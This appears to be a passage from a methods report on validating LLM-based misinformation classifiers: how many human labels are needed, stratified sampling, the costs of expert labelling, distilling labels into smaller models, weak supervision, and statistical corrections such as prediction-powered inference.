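Measuring accuracy takes far fewer labels than measuring recall, because every labelled post can be used, not only the misinformation. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a study of English grammar, recommends a margin of error of one percentage point. For an accuracy of 96%, that takes about 1,476 labelled items. For a recall of 95%, it would take about 91,000 randomly sampled posts if 2% of posts were misinformation. This may be one reason why researchers so often report accuracy.

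The amount of testing also multiplies with the number of topics and languages. The next table assumes that a team has found 203 misinformation posts and 203 acceptable ones for each combination of topic and language without reading thousands of random posts.

| Scope of one yes/no label | Examples | Test posts |
|---|---|---|
| One topic, one language | 8 | 406 |
| Ten topics, one language | 80 | 4,060 |
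| Ten topics, five languages | 400 | 20,300 |

Even on this generous assumption, testing takes about 50 times as many posts as prompting. A team can use fewer posts by testing all topics and languages together, but the average could then look good even if the classifier misses half of the misinformation in one language. Human-labelled tests limit scaling far more than hand-written examples do.

### Sampling the posts that the model did not flag

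Random sampling seems wasteful when only 2% of posts are misinformation, because about 98% of the labels go to acceptable posts. Stratified sampling divides the collection into groups, labels a different share of each, and weights each group's results by its size.

Suppose a collection has 100,000 posts, 2,000 of which are misinformation. A classifier flags 3,860 posts, 1,900 of them correctly, and misses the other 100 misinformation posts among the 96,140 it doesn't flag. Labelling 400 of the flagged posts is enough to measure precision to within five percentage points.

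If people label only flagged posts, estimated recall will be 100% however many misinformation posts the classifier missed, because every one they find is one it caught. They also need to label unflagged posts, of which only one in 961 is misinformation. A random sample of 10,150 posts would contain about ten missed posts, and nearly all the uncertainty about recall comes from that small count. To estimate recall as precisely from separate samples of flagged and unflagged posts, people would still need to find about ten missed posts, which means labelling some 9,500 unflagged ones. With the 400 flagged posts, the total is 9,900, so stratifying this way saves almost no labelling.

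Predicting where the missed posts are reduces the number of labels needed. Suppose 5,000 of the unflagged posts look doubtful, because another model flagged them or the classifier's own score was close to the cut-off, and that these 5,000 contain 80 of the 100 missed posts. An efficient design would label about 1,200 of the doubtful posts, 2,600 of the other 91,140 unflagged posts and 400 flagged ones, for a total of about 4,200 labels, less than half the number in the random sample. Each missed post found in the doubtful group would represent about four posts, and each one found in the remainder about 35.

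This design is less safe than the formula implies. The 2,600 posts from the remainder would contain less than one misinformation post on average, and even if labellers found none, the remainder could still contain about 100 missed posts. These would be misinformation that no model flagged, which the model-selected cancer posts also left almost untested.

*The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a sensible compromise for a rare label on survey answers. A model had given the label to about 10% of the answers, so a random sample of 200 would have contained only about 20 positives. The researchers drew 100 answers at random and chose another 100 using a draft prompt's labels, 55 labelled positive and 45 negative. They reported agreement for the random half separately, because choosing answers by a model's label can inflate agreement with the model. Each human rater found only 9 to 13 positive answers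 in the random half, so its margins of error were wide.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a formula for the number of human reviews a team needs when it also has a model's ratings. Even modestly accurate ratings reduce that number. They help less with recall, because a yes/no classifier gives the posts it misses the same label as acceptable posts.

### What expert labels cost

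Medical labels vary a lot in price. *ProMedical* (2026), a project on medical AI, paid licensed physicians $4 per item. The experts in *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) had a slower task, checking medical claims from start to finish. Each claim took about 20 minutes and cost about $7 to $12, at $22 to $35 an hour. Hiring five experts also took four weeks, 117 applications, 19 trial tasks and seven interviews.

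In the opioid study, the clinical researchers took about three minutes per video. They made 780 judgements of the 310 videos, which amounted to about 39 hours of unpaid work. Jung and colleagues estimate that experts would need 8,209 hours to label all 164,085 videos in a larger collection, at a cost of at least $59,500 based on the US federal minimum wage. At $22 to $35 an hour, the cost would be $181,000 to $287,000.

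At three minutes per post, one expert would need about 508 hours to label a random test sample of 10,150 posts, which would cost $11,000 to $18,000. Classifying 100,000 posts with Claude Sonnet 4.6 would cost only about $156 at the prices Lee and colleagues paid. A non-expert could reduce the expert's hours by setting aside the posts that make no health claim.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) notes that manual labelling can still be cheaper than using a model for small projects once researchers count the time they spend on prompts.

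Using a model as a second annotator also reduces human labelling. *When Hate Meets Facts* (Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin, 2026) sorted 1,615 claims from a white supremacist forum by whether they were worth fact-checking. One person and a model labelled every claim, and a human judge decided the 754 cases (47%) where they disagreed or the model's own answers conflicted. The judge chose the person's label in 78% of these cases and the model's in 18%. This took 2,369 human labels, compared with 4,918 for three people and a judge. The final labels from the two methods agreed well, with a kappa of 0.80.

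The 0.80 is probably too high, because the same person's labels went into both sets. Ocampo and colleagues also chose the model from 24 combinations of model and prompt by how well it agreed with that person, so they needed that person's labels first. Even so, the method halves the human labelling, and because every claim still has a human label, posts don't get through just because a model failed to flag them.

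### Choosing a prompt on the test posts

A team that tries many prompts on its test posts and reports the best score will tend to overestimate its classifier's performance. Each score depends partly on luck, and choosing the highest favours prompts that were lucky on those posts.

If 20 prompts each have a true accuracy of 88% and make unrelated mistakes, the highest score among them will average about 91% on 390 test posts and about 94% on 100. Real prompts share many of their mistakes, so the highest score usually overstates accuracy by less than this.

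*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) tested GPT-3 and other early models. Prompts that researchers chose using held-out labels scored 5 to 7 points higher than prompts they chose using only the few examples a few-shot user is supposed to have. Earlier work had therefore overestimated what the models could do with a handful of labels.

Studies still commonly choose models and prompts using the test set. Jung and colleagues compared 20 combinations of model and prompt on the videos they used for testing. GPT-4o with examples was consistently best across the eight myths, so luck probably explains little of its lead, and a later check of the full system on 100 new videos gave similar scores. Pessianzadeh and colleagues compared up to 126 combinations on their 390 posts. The top few were within half a point of each other, so their order is almost no evidence of which is best. In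 the WhatsApp study, only the number of examples was chosen using the test data, and scores barely changed beyond eight examples, so this choice probably inflated them by a negligible amount.

The remedy is to keep two sets of labelled posts, one for making choices and one for the final test. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, did this while revising codebooks for political texts. Their final test used 1,045 documents that had not been available during the revisions, with about 100 per class where the collection contained that many. With 100 posts in a class, the margin of error for a recall of 95% is about four percentage points.

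*LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* (Ativo, Tran and colleagues, 2026) only partly separated the data used to choose a method from the data used to test it. It compared three prompts for sorting tweets about disasters on separate validation tweets, where scores ranged only from 0.601 to 0.613 and the simplest prompt scored highest. But it chose between four OpenAI models using results on the training and test tweets.

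### Different labels, different conclusions

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that restructuring a prompt's clauses without changing its meaning shifted labelling results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings. Swapping in synonyms shifted them by about 3 points, which could be chance. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found this sensitivity to wording mainly in interpretive tasks, where the label depends more on a category's boundary than on facts. Classifying misinformation requires both factual and interpretive judgements. Whether "Freezing kills every germ" is misinformation is mostly a question of fact, but the label for an insinuating joke about vaccines depends on where the category's boundary is drawn.

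Different labels can lead researchers to different findings. Suppose 2% of posts are misinformation on each of two forums, one polite and one angry. A classifier catches 95% of the misinformation on both, but wrongly flags 3% of the acceptable posts on the polite forum and 6% on the angry one. It will flag 4.8% of the polite forum's posts and 7.8% of the angry one's. With 5,000 posts from each, this difference is far too large to be due to chance, even though both forums have the same rate of misinformation. Labelling more posts with the same model would make the false result look more certain.

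In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues tested how often labels from language models lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science, including COVID-19 misinformation and fake news, with 18 models and several prompts per task. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether posts containing a certain keyword are more likely to get a certain label. Judged against the results from human labels, the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about half the time.

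The measure is rather strict, because it counts a conclusion as wrong even when the result only moves from just above to just below the threshold of statistical significance. In most errors, the models' labels missed a real effect. The models are also older than today's best. However, Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, so the remaining texts were easier to label than an ordinary collection.

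In Baumann and colleagues' statistical model, the choice between few-shot and zero-shot prompts explained only 0.1% of the variation the model accounted for, which was itself just 15% of the total. Yet for 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no significant effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. Because a researcher could keep trying combinations until one gives a significant effect, they advise reporting every combination tried.

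They found that 100 human labels control false positives better than 100,000 model labels. Using 100 human labels alone gave a false-positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and uncorrected model labels. But labelling at random gave only 8%, because random labels seldom show an effect of any kind. A low false-positive rate is of little use if a study misses most real effects, as one with only 100 labels would. Statistical corrections that use a random subset of human labels also reduced false positives, but they increased the rate of missed effects.

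In other re-analyses, the results also depended on which model did the labelling. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) cites work by Yang and colleagues on 14 published studies, in which agreement between pairs of models had an alpha of only 0.16 to 0.69. Switching models sometimes changed whether a result was statistically significant. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) re-analysed an experiment on teaching pupils to write arguments, using eight models to score the essays. The estimated effect of the lessons varied by model, and models whose scores correlated better with a human standard didn't reliably give less biased estimates.

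Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, are more optimistic. The three researchers and 13 models labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, and the models disagreed most on the texts that divided the researchers. Clarifying a vague codebook raised agreement among both models and researchers. On this view, when a model disagrees with a human label, the cause may be an unclear rule instead of a mistake by the model.

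That is a fair point about ambiguous texts, but the standard for comparison was fairly low. The three researchers deliberately didn't practise together or discuss difficult cases, unlike the WhatsApp professionals, who might have been harder to match. Even with equal agreement, the errors could all lean in one direction, as on the angry forum. Nakamura and colleagues suggest sending people the texts on which models disagree, which should be a cheap way to find gaps in a codebook but won't find the posts that every model gets wrong.

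### When the model changes

Providers can change a model after a study ends, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in 2023, and they also withdraw versions. Ativo and colleagues could not exactly reproduce an earlier GPT-4 result on the disaster tweets because the version was no longer available. Pessianzadeh and colleagues chose relatively stable versions and set the randomness of the answers to zero, but warn that provider updates may still change the labels.

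Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, call a result replicable if the same data, code and model reproduce it, and robust if other reasonable models and prompts give something similar. They recommend using open-weight models, which a team can store and rerun, and running the classifier many times to report the spread of its scores instead of a single figure.

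Stored models seem steadier. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera discuss work by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling in which repeated runs over several months varied more for commercial models than for crowd workers, while a locally installed Llama varied less than the workers. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the workers came from a single pool and that several pools might have varied more. They add that a perfectly stable classifier can make the same mistakes every time.

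Checking a new version of a model takes little human work if the team has kept its test posts. The team can run both versions on the same 406 posts for about a dollar and read only the posts whose labels changed. A new topic, language or definition takes much more work because it needs new human labels. Keeping some of the stored posts private would also stop later models from learning their labels.

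## Turning a few labelled examples into many labels

Human labels are the most expensive part of a prompted classifier, so researchers try to get more use out of a few hundred of them. They can train a small model on a large model's labels, combine a model's answers to many simple questions into one label, have people check a model's proposed labels, or use a random human-labelled sample to correct the totals computed from a model's labels.

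### Training a small model on a large model's labels

A large model, the teacher, labels a few thousand posts. A team then fine-tunes an encoder model, the student, on those labels as if people had written them. The student labels the remaining posts at almost no cost.

Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, used this method to find tweets that report a concrete computer security threat. Two experts labelled 2,000 tweets, and the researchers kept the 1,897 on which they agreed, setting aside 400 of those for the final test. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters and no examples in its prompt, labelled another 11,451 tweets. The researchers then trained four students on different sets of labels, with these F1 scores:

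| Student | 1,497 human labels | 1,497 machine labels | 11,451 machine labels | 1,497 human and 11,451 machine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTI-BERT | 0.954 | 0.924 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| CySecBERT | 0.951 | 0.922 | 0.933 | 0.936 |
| SecRoBERTa | 0.935 | 0.902 | 0.924 | 0.939 |
| SecureBERT 2.0 | 0.947 | 0.917 | 0.926 | 0.945 |

Student models trained only on machine labels reached about 98% of the F1 of those trained on human labels, and the fees for using the labelling models were less than 70 cents. But one human label was much more useful than one machine label, and even students trained on seven times as many machine labels did not reach the same F1. Adding the machine labels to the human ones made CTI-BERT and CySecBERT clearly worse.

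The student models also made the teacher's kind of mistake, labelling irrelevant tweets as relevant. Llama caught 94% of the relevant tweets in a labelled sample, but its precision was only 0.91. CTI-BERT's precision fell from 0.965 when trained on human labels to 0.922 when trained on Llama's, while its recall stayed at 0.94. Its false-alarm rate therefore rose from roughly 5% to 13%. This lowered precision only slightly because about 62% of the tweets were relevant, but it would have halved precision if only 2% had been relevant.

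Relevance is also easier to judge than truth. The prompt told Llama to look for a specific named threat, such as a known vulnerability or piece of malware, which is usually visible in the tweet. The study didn't save much human work, since it used 1,000 human-labelled tweets to choose the teacher and 400 more for the test.

Machine labels help most when there are few human ones. On the disaster tweets, Ativo and colleagues trained an encoder on five human labels for each of eight to ten categories, and it reached a macro-F1 of 0.423. When they added GPT-4o's labels for the other tweets and trained two encoders that learned from each other, the score rose to 0.608. The same method with an encoder's labels instead of GPT-4o's scored 0.396, so the gain came from GPT-4o. With 50 human labels per category, the GPT-4o method scored 0.645, slightly below the 0.655 of an encoder that labelled the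 remaining tweets itself and retrained on them.

But the method needed more human work than labelling five tweets per category. The researchers drew those examples from tweets that people had already labelled, and had another 224 to 954 labelled tweets per disaster for tuning the models. Only 13 of the 2,753 training tweets about Cyclone Idai concern missing or found people, so a team starting without labels would have to read about 1,000 tweets to find five. GPT-4o also did better on some categories than others, with an F1 of 0.885 for reports of injured or dead people but 0.526 for urgent requests, which rescuers would probably most want to see.

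More machine labels eventually stop helping. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, explain this by splitting the student's error into two parts:

error ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)]

P stands for the labels people would give, P_S for the teacher's labels and P̂ for what the student has learned. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and E is an average over possible training sets. Extra training posts shrink the second term, the gap between student and teacher, but not the first, the gap between teacher and people. If a teacher mislabelled one post in ten at random, a student with enough posts could still learn which label is usually right. If the teacher instead flags every angry post about vaccines, the student will learn to treat anger as a sign of misinformation.

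Lu and Smith trained RoBERTa on labels from two small Qwen2.5 models. On film reviews, it was less than one point less accurate than when trained on human labels. On tweets sorted by whether they contained hate speech or merely offensive language, a dataset with very uneven classes, its macro-F1 fell from 0.75 with human labels to 0.57 with labels from the larger Qwen model. Both the Qwen models and RoBERTa did worst on the rare classes, so the method may also do poorly on misinformation where it is rare. RoBERTa's predictions also varied more between training runs. On political manifestos, five runs agreed on 82% of the texts with human labels, but on only 30% with labels from the larger Qwen model.

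Some of this loss can be recovered. Lu and Smith ran Qwen several times with different examples in the prompt and substituted human labels wherever its answer changed, which brought the macro-F1 on the hate-speech tweets back to 0.74. Substituting human labels where Qwen was least certain brought it only to 0.61. They say that these methods recover 60–75% of the loss, but by their own scores the first recovers more than 90% of the lost macro-F1 on the two hardest datasets and the second recovers little. They acknowledge that the loss would also be smaller with a stronger teacher.

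Raza, Paulen-Patterson and Ding (2024), in *Fake News Detection*, applied the method to misinformation. GPT-4 Turbo, with two examples in its prompt, labelled 10,000 political news articles as real or fake, and eight people reviewed the labels. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on most of these articles, had an F1 of 0.897, compared with 0.661 for Mistral with five examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning.

The test articles got their labels in the same way as the training articles, so the 0.897 measures how well RoBERTa predicts GPT-4 Turbo's reviewed labels, which it can do without being good at spotting false news. For example, "losers" and "coward" are among the most prominent words in the articles labelled fake, so a model that learned to associate insults with fake news would score well. Raza and colleagues also conclude that their labels are more accurate than labels based on each outlet's reputation,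 because RoBERTa scored only 0.836 on a collection labelled that way. But the two scores come from different articles, and consistent labels are easy to learn whether or not they are right.

### Many small questions instead of one

A model may answer "Does this article cite any experts?" more reliably than "Is this article misinformation?" Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Veracity Classification with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals*, built a system called PASTEL on this idea, and published the final version in 2025. It works in three steps:

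1. A version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters reads a news article and answers 19 separate questions with "yes", "no" or "unsure". They cover the warning signs that journalists look for, such as missing evidence, sensational language, a misleading title and bad spelling.
2. A statistical model works out how much weight each question deserves, using the answers for a large set of articles but no human verdicts.
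3. The weighted answers for a new article give a verdict of misinformation or not.

The second step is an example of weak supervision, or learning from cheap signals that are individually unreliable. It seems impossible to find out which questions are reliable without knowing which articles are false, but the pattern of agreement contains the information. Suppose that questions A, B and C each point to the right verdict with some unknown accuracy, which is the same for true and false articles, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Let e be twice a question's accuracy minus one, so that e is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. For any two questions:

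2 × (share of articles on which A and B agree) − 1 = e_A × e_B

If A and B agree on 74% of articles, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The only positive values that fit are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so we can work out, without anyone checking an article, that the answers to A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time.

PASTEL's statistical model is more elaborate than this and allows for pairs of questions that tend to get the same answer. It is still vulnerable to mistakes shared by many questions, which can arise because one language model answers all 19. If Llama 2 tends to mark down gossip columns, it will do so on several questions, and the statistical model will treat that agreement as a sign of accuracy.

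Leite and colleagues tested PASTEL on two collections of political news (PolitiFact and FakeNewsAMT) and two of celebrity news (GossipCop and Celebrity). They compared it with asking Llama 2 directly whether each article contained misinformation, and with RoBERTa fine-tuned on human labels.

| Macro-F1 | PolitiFact | FakeNewsAMT | GossipCop | Celebrity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, one direct question | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
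| PASTEL | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| RoBERTa, human labels | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

PASTEL's average was 38.3% higher than direct questioning's and 86.7% of RoBERTa's. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and a current model would probably do much better on the direct question, so PASTEL's lead over direct questioning may have shrunk.

The comparison is more favourable to PASTEL when each system is trained on one collection and tested on the other three. PASTEL's macro-F1 then averaged 0.75 and RoBERTa's 0.46. RoBERTa came close to PASTEL when it moved from one celebrity collection to the other, scoring 0.74 against 0.81 in one direction and tying at 0.69 in the other. It failed when it moved from politics to celebrities, scoring 0.25 and 0.21 on GossipCop. Calling every GossipCop article misinformation would score 0.18, so RoBERTa was probably doing almost that. A few dozen labelled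 celebrity articles might have been enough to correct its cut-off for calling an article misinformation. But a team facing a new topic may not have even those, and PASTEL would work without them.

On average, PASTEL missed 33% of the misinformation and wrongly flagged 11% of the other articles. The misinformation it caught showed an average of 7.6 of the 19 warning signs, while the misinformation it missed showed 0.9. So it misses false articles that look credible, such as financial news in which someone has changed only a number.

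These questions also seem poorly suited to social media posts. They include whether the text contains the author's personal opinions, whether it lacks citations, and whether it uses capitals or strings of exclamation marks. Most posts by cancer patients would fail the first two. A team could write questions suited to posts, such as whether the writer recommends a treatment or only asks about it, but nobody has shown that the weights would then be right. The 19 questions also require 19 calls to the model for every article.

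### People checking the model's labels

People can usually confirm or correct a label faster than they can choose one. Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection*, measured the difference on English tweets containing Russian propaganda. Three annotators chose the main propaganda technique in each tweet from a list of 14, such as name-calling or whataboutism. Working without help on 355 tweets, they averaged 152 seconds per tweet, and their agreement was barely above chance, with an alpha of 0.12. All three chose the same technique for only 8% of the tweets.

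The researchers then had Llama 3.3 mark the propagandistic phrases in other tweets and name the technique in each. Its prompt contained definitions and one invented example per technique, written by hand and reviewed by three of the researchers. When annotators saw the marked phrases, they needed 41 seconds per tweet, and alpha rose to 0.59.

Higher agreement may mean that the suggestions helped annotators see the same things, or that they all deferred to the same model. To reduce deference, the researchers hid the technique that Llama had chosen for the tweet as a whole. This gave little protection because annotators could often guess the technique. In tweets with at least three marked phrases, the label on the first phrase matched the hidden label 77% of the time.

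The annotators' majority choice agreed with the hidden label at a kappa of 0.84, much higher than their agreement with one another. Part of the difference arises because a majority vote is steadier than a single annotator. Where no two annotators agreed, the researchers used a prediction from the model, which makes the figure slightly less reliable. But we would also expect this gap if the annotators were mostly following Llama. The experiment can't show whether they were, because the second round also used different tweets, replaced one annotator and came after the other two had practised. Sahitaj and colleagues list both learning and over-reliance on the model as risks. A better test would withhold the model's suggestions for a random tenth of the tweets and include some deliberately wrong ones in the rest.

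Reviewers also can't correct mistakes in tweets they aren't shown. Llama found no propaganda in 94 of the tweets that people had earlier labelled as propaganda. The researchers left these out of the second round, although they judged that about 30 of them contained fairly clear propaganda.

Time pressure makes reviewers more likely to defer to a model's label. Each of Raza and colleagues' eight reviewers went through all 10,000 articles in four weeks, which works out to 500 per working day, or less than a minute per article in an eight-hour day. That is too little time to check a political news story, so the reviewers could do little more than judge whether GPT-4 Turbo's label looked reasonable.

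Ocampo and colleagues designed their procedure to prevent deference to the model. A person labelled the white supremacist forum's claims without seeing the model's labels. The judge who settled disagreements saw both labels in random order and did not know which came from the model, so bias against machines cannot explain the judge's strong preference for the person's labels.

### Correcting a total with a random sample

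Many studies don't need a correct label for every post. They need to know how common misinformation is, or whether it is more common in one place than another, and for this a modest random sample can correct the model's errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the general method. For a share or an average, the formula is:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)

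The first term is the average of the model's labels f over N posts that nobody has checked. The second is the model's average error on n posts that people have also labelled, where y is the human label. Subtracting this error makes the estimate right on average, however bad the model is. Survey statisticians have long used the same method. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) cites estimating disease prevalence as a typical use.

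Suppose that a model flags 5% of a collection of 100,000 posts. People check a random 400 of the 5,000 flagged posts and find that 240 are misinformation, so precision is 60%. They also check a random 2,000 of the 95,000 unflagged posts and find 10 that the model missed, or 0.5%. The corrected prevalence is:

0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.005 = 0.030 + 0.00475 = 3.5%

The collection should therefore contain about 3,475 misinformation posts, of which the model caught 3,000 and missed 475. Angelopoulos and colleagues' formula gives the same answer. Wrong flags make up 2% of the collection and missed posts 0.475%, so the model overestimates the share of misinformation by the difference, 1.525 points. Subtracting that from the 5% of posts it flagged leaves 3.475%.

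The prevalence formula that uses a classifier's recall and specificity gave badly wrong estimates when the specificity was off by one percentage point. This correction avoids that problem because its error rates come from the same collection.

The margin of error depends on how the team chooses the 2,400 posts and uses the model's labels:

| Method, with 2,400 human labels | Estimated prevalence |
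|---|---|
| Random sample, ignoring the model | 3.5% ± 0.7 points |
| Random sample, full correction | 3.5% ± 0.6 points |
| Random sample, tuned correction | 3.5% ± 0.5 points |
| 400 flagged and 2,000 unflagged posts | 3.5% ± 0.4 points |

The full correction gains little from a plain random sample, which would contain only about 120 flagged posts. The tuned version multiplies the model's labels by a number λ between 0 and 1 in both parts of the formula, so that a poor model has less influence. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased. Sampling flagged posts more heavily works best, and a plain random sample would need about 9,000 labels to match it.

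How much a model helps depends on how closely its labels follow the human ones. As a rule of thumb, the number of human labels needed falls by about R² × 100%, where R is the correlation between the two sets of labels (*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2026). In the example, R² is about 0.5, so the tuned correction roughly halves the number of human labels needed. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), a tuned correction using a language model's preferences, which correlated only weakly with people's, barely improved on human labels alone. When misinformation is rare, R² falls quickly as false alarms increase.

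### Comparisons between groups

Corrections matter even more when researchers relate misinformation to something else, such as the platform or the date. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a study whose machine labels were 90% accurate. The labels' errors were related to the characteristics under study, as when a classifier wrongly flags posts more often on an angry forum than on a polite one. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

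Their method, design-based supervised learning, gives each post a corrected value to use in the analysis:

corrected value = model's label + (human label − model's label) ÷ π

The last part applies only to posts that people checked, and π is the probability that the team would choose that post for checking. The full method replaces the model's raw label with a prediction that also uses other facts about the post. Any sampling scheme works if the team knows π for every post and π is never zero. Checking whichever posts look interesting breaks this rule, and so does checking only flagged posts, because unflagged posts then have no chance of selection.

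The rule allows a careful choice of which posts to label. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) describes work by Gligorić and colleagues that uses a model's stated confidence to decide which items people should label. Stated confidence is often unreliable, but dividing by π keeps the estimate unbiased, so poor confidence scores can only waste labels.

Correcting each group separately requires human labels from each group. Jamie and colleagues compared TikTok searches worded in different ways and had 50 human-labelled items for the whole audit, which they say is too few to estimate error rates for each wording.

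The human labels also have to be independent of the model's. If the checkers see the model's label and defer to it, they will find too few errors and the correction will be too small. The sample also shouldn't include posts used as examples in the prompt or to choose the prompt. The corrected prevalence is an estimate of the share of posts the checkers would have labelled as misinformation if they had read them all, so a panel with a different standard for misinformation would get a different figure.

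### Why individual labels stay wrong

In the worked example, the team chose each flagged post for checking with a probability of 0.08. A flagged post that turned out to be acceptable gets a corrected value of 1 + (0 − 1) ÷ 0.08, or −11.5. The team chose each unflagged post with a probability of about 0.021, so a missed misinformation post gets 47.5. All the other posts keep their 1 or 0. The sum over the collection is:

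4,840 × 1 + 160 × (−11.5) + 10 × 47.5 = 3,475

The total is right, but a value of −11.5 or 47.5 makes no sense as a label for one post. Each checked mistake represents about 12 unchecked mistakes among the flagged posts, or about 47 among the unflagged ones, and the calculation doesn't identify which posts those are. Only the 2,400 posts that people read have corrected labels.

This is good enough for a researcher reporting that 3.5% of posts are misinformation, but not for a moderator, because about 1,840 of the unchecked flagged posts are acceptable and nothing distinguishes them from the others. Reading the remaining 4,600 flagged posts at a minute each would take about 77 hours and remove the false alarms, but about 465 misinformation posts would remain among the 93,000 unflagged posts that nobody had read.
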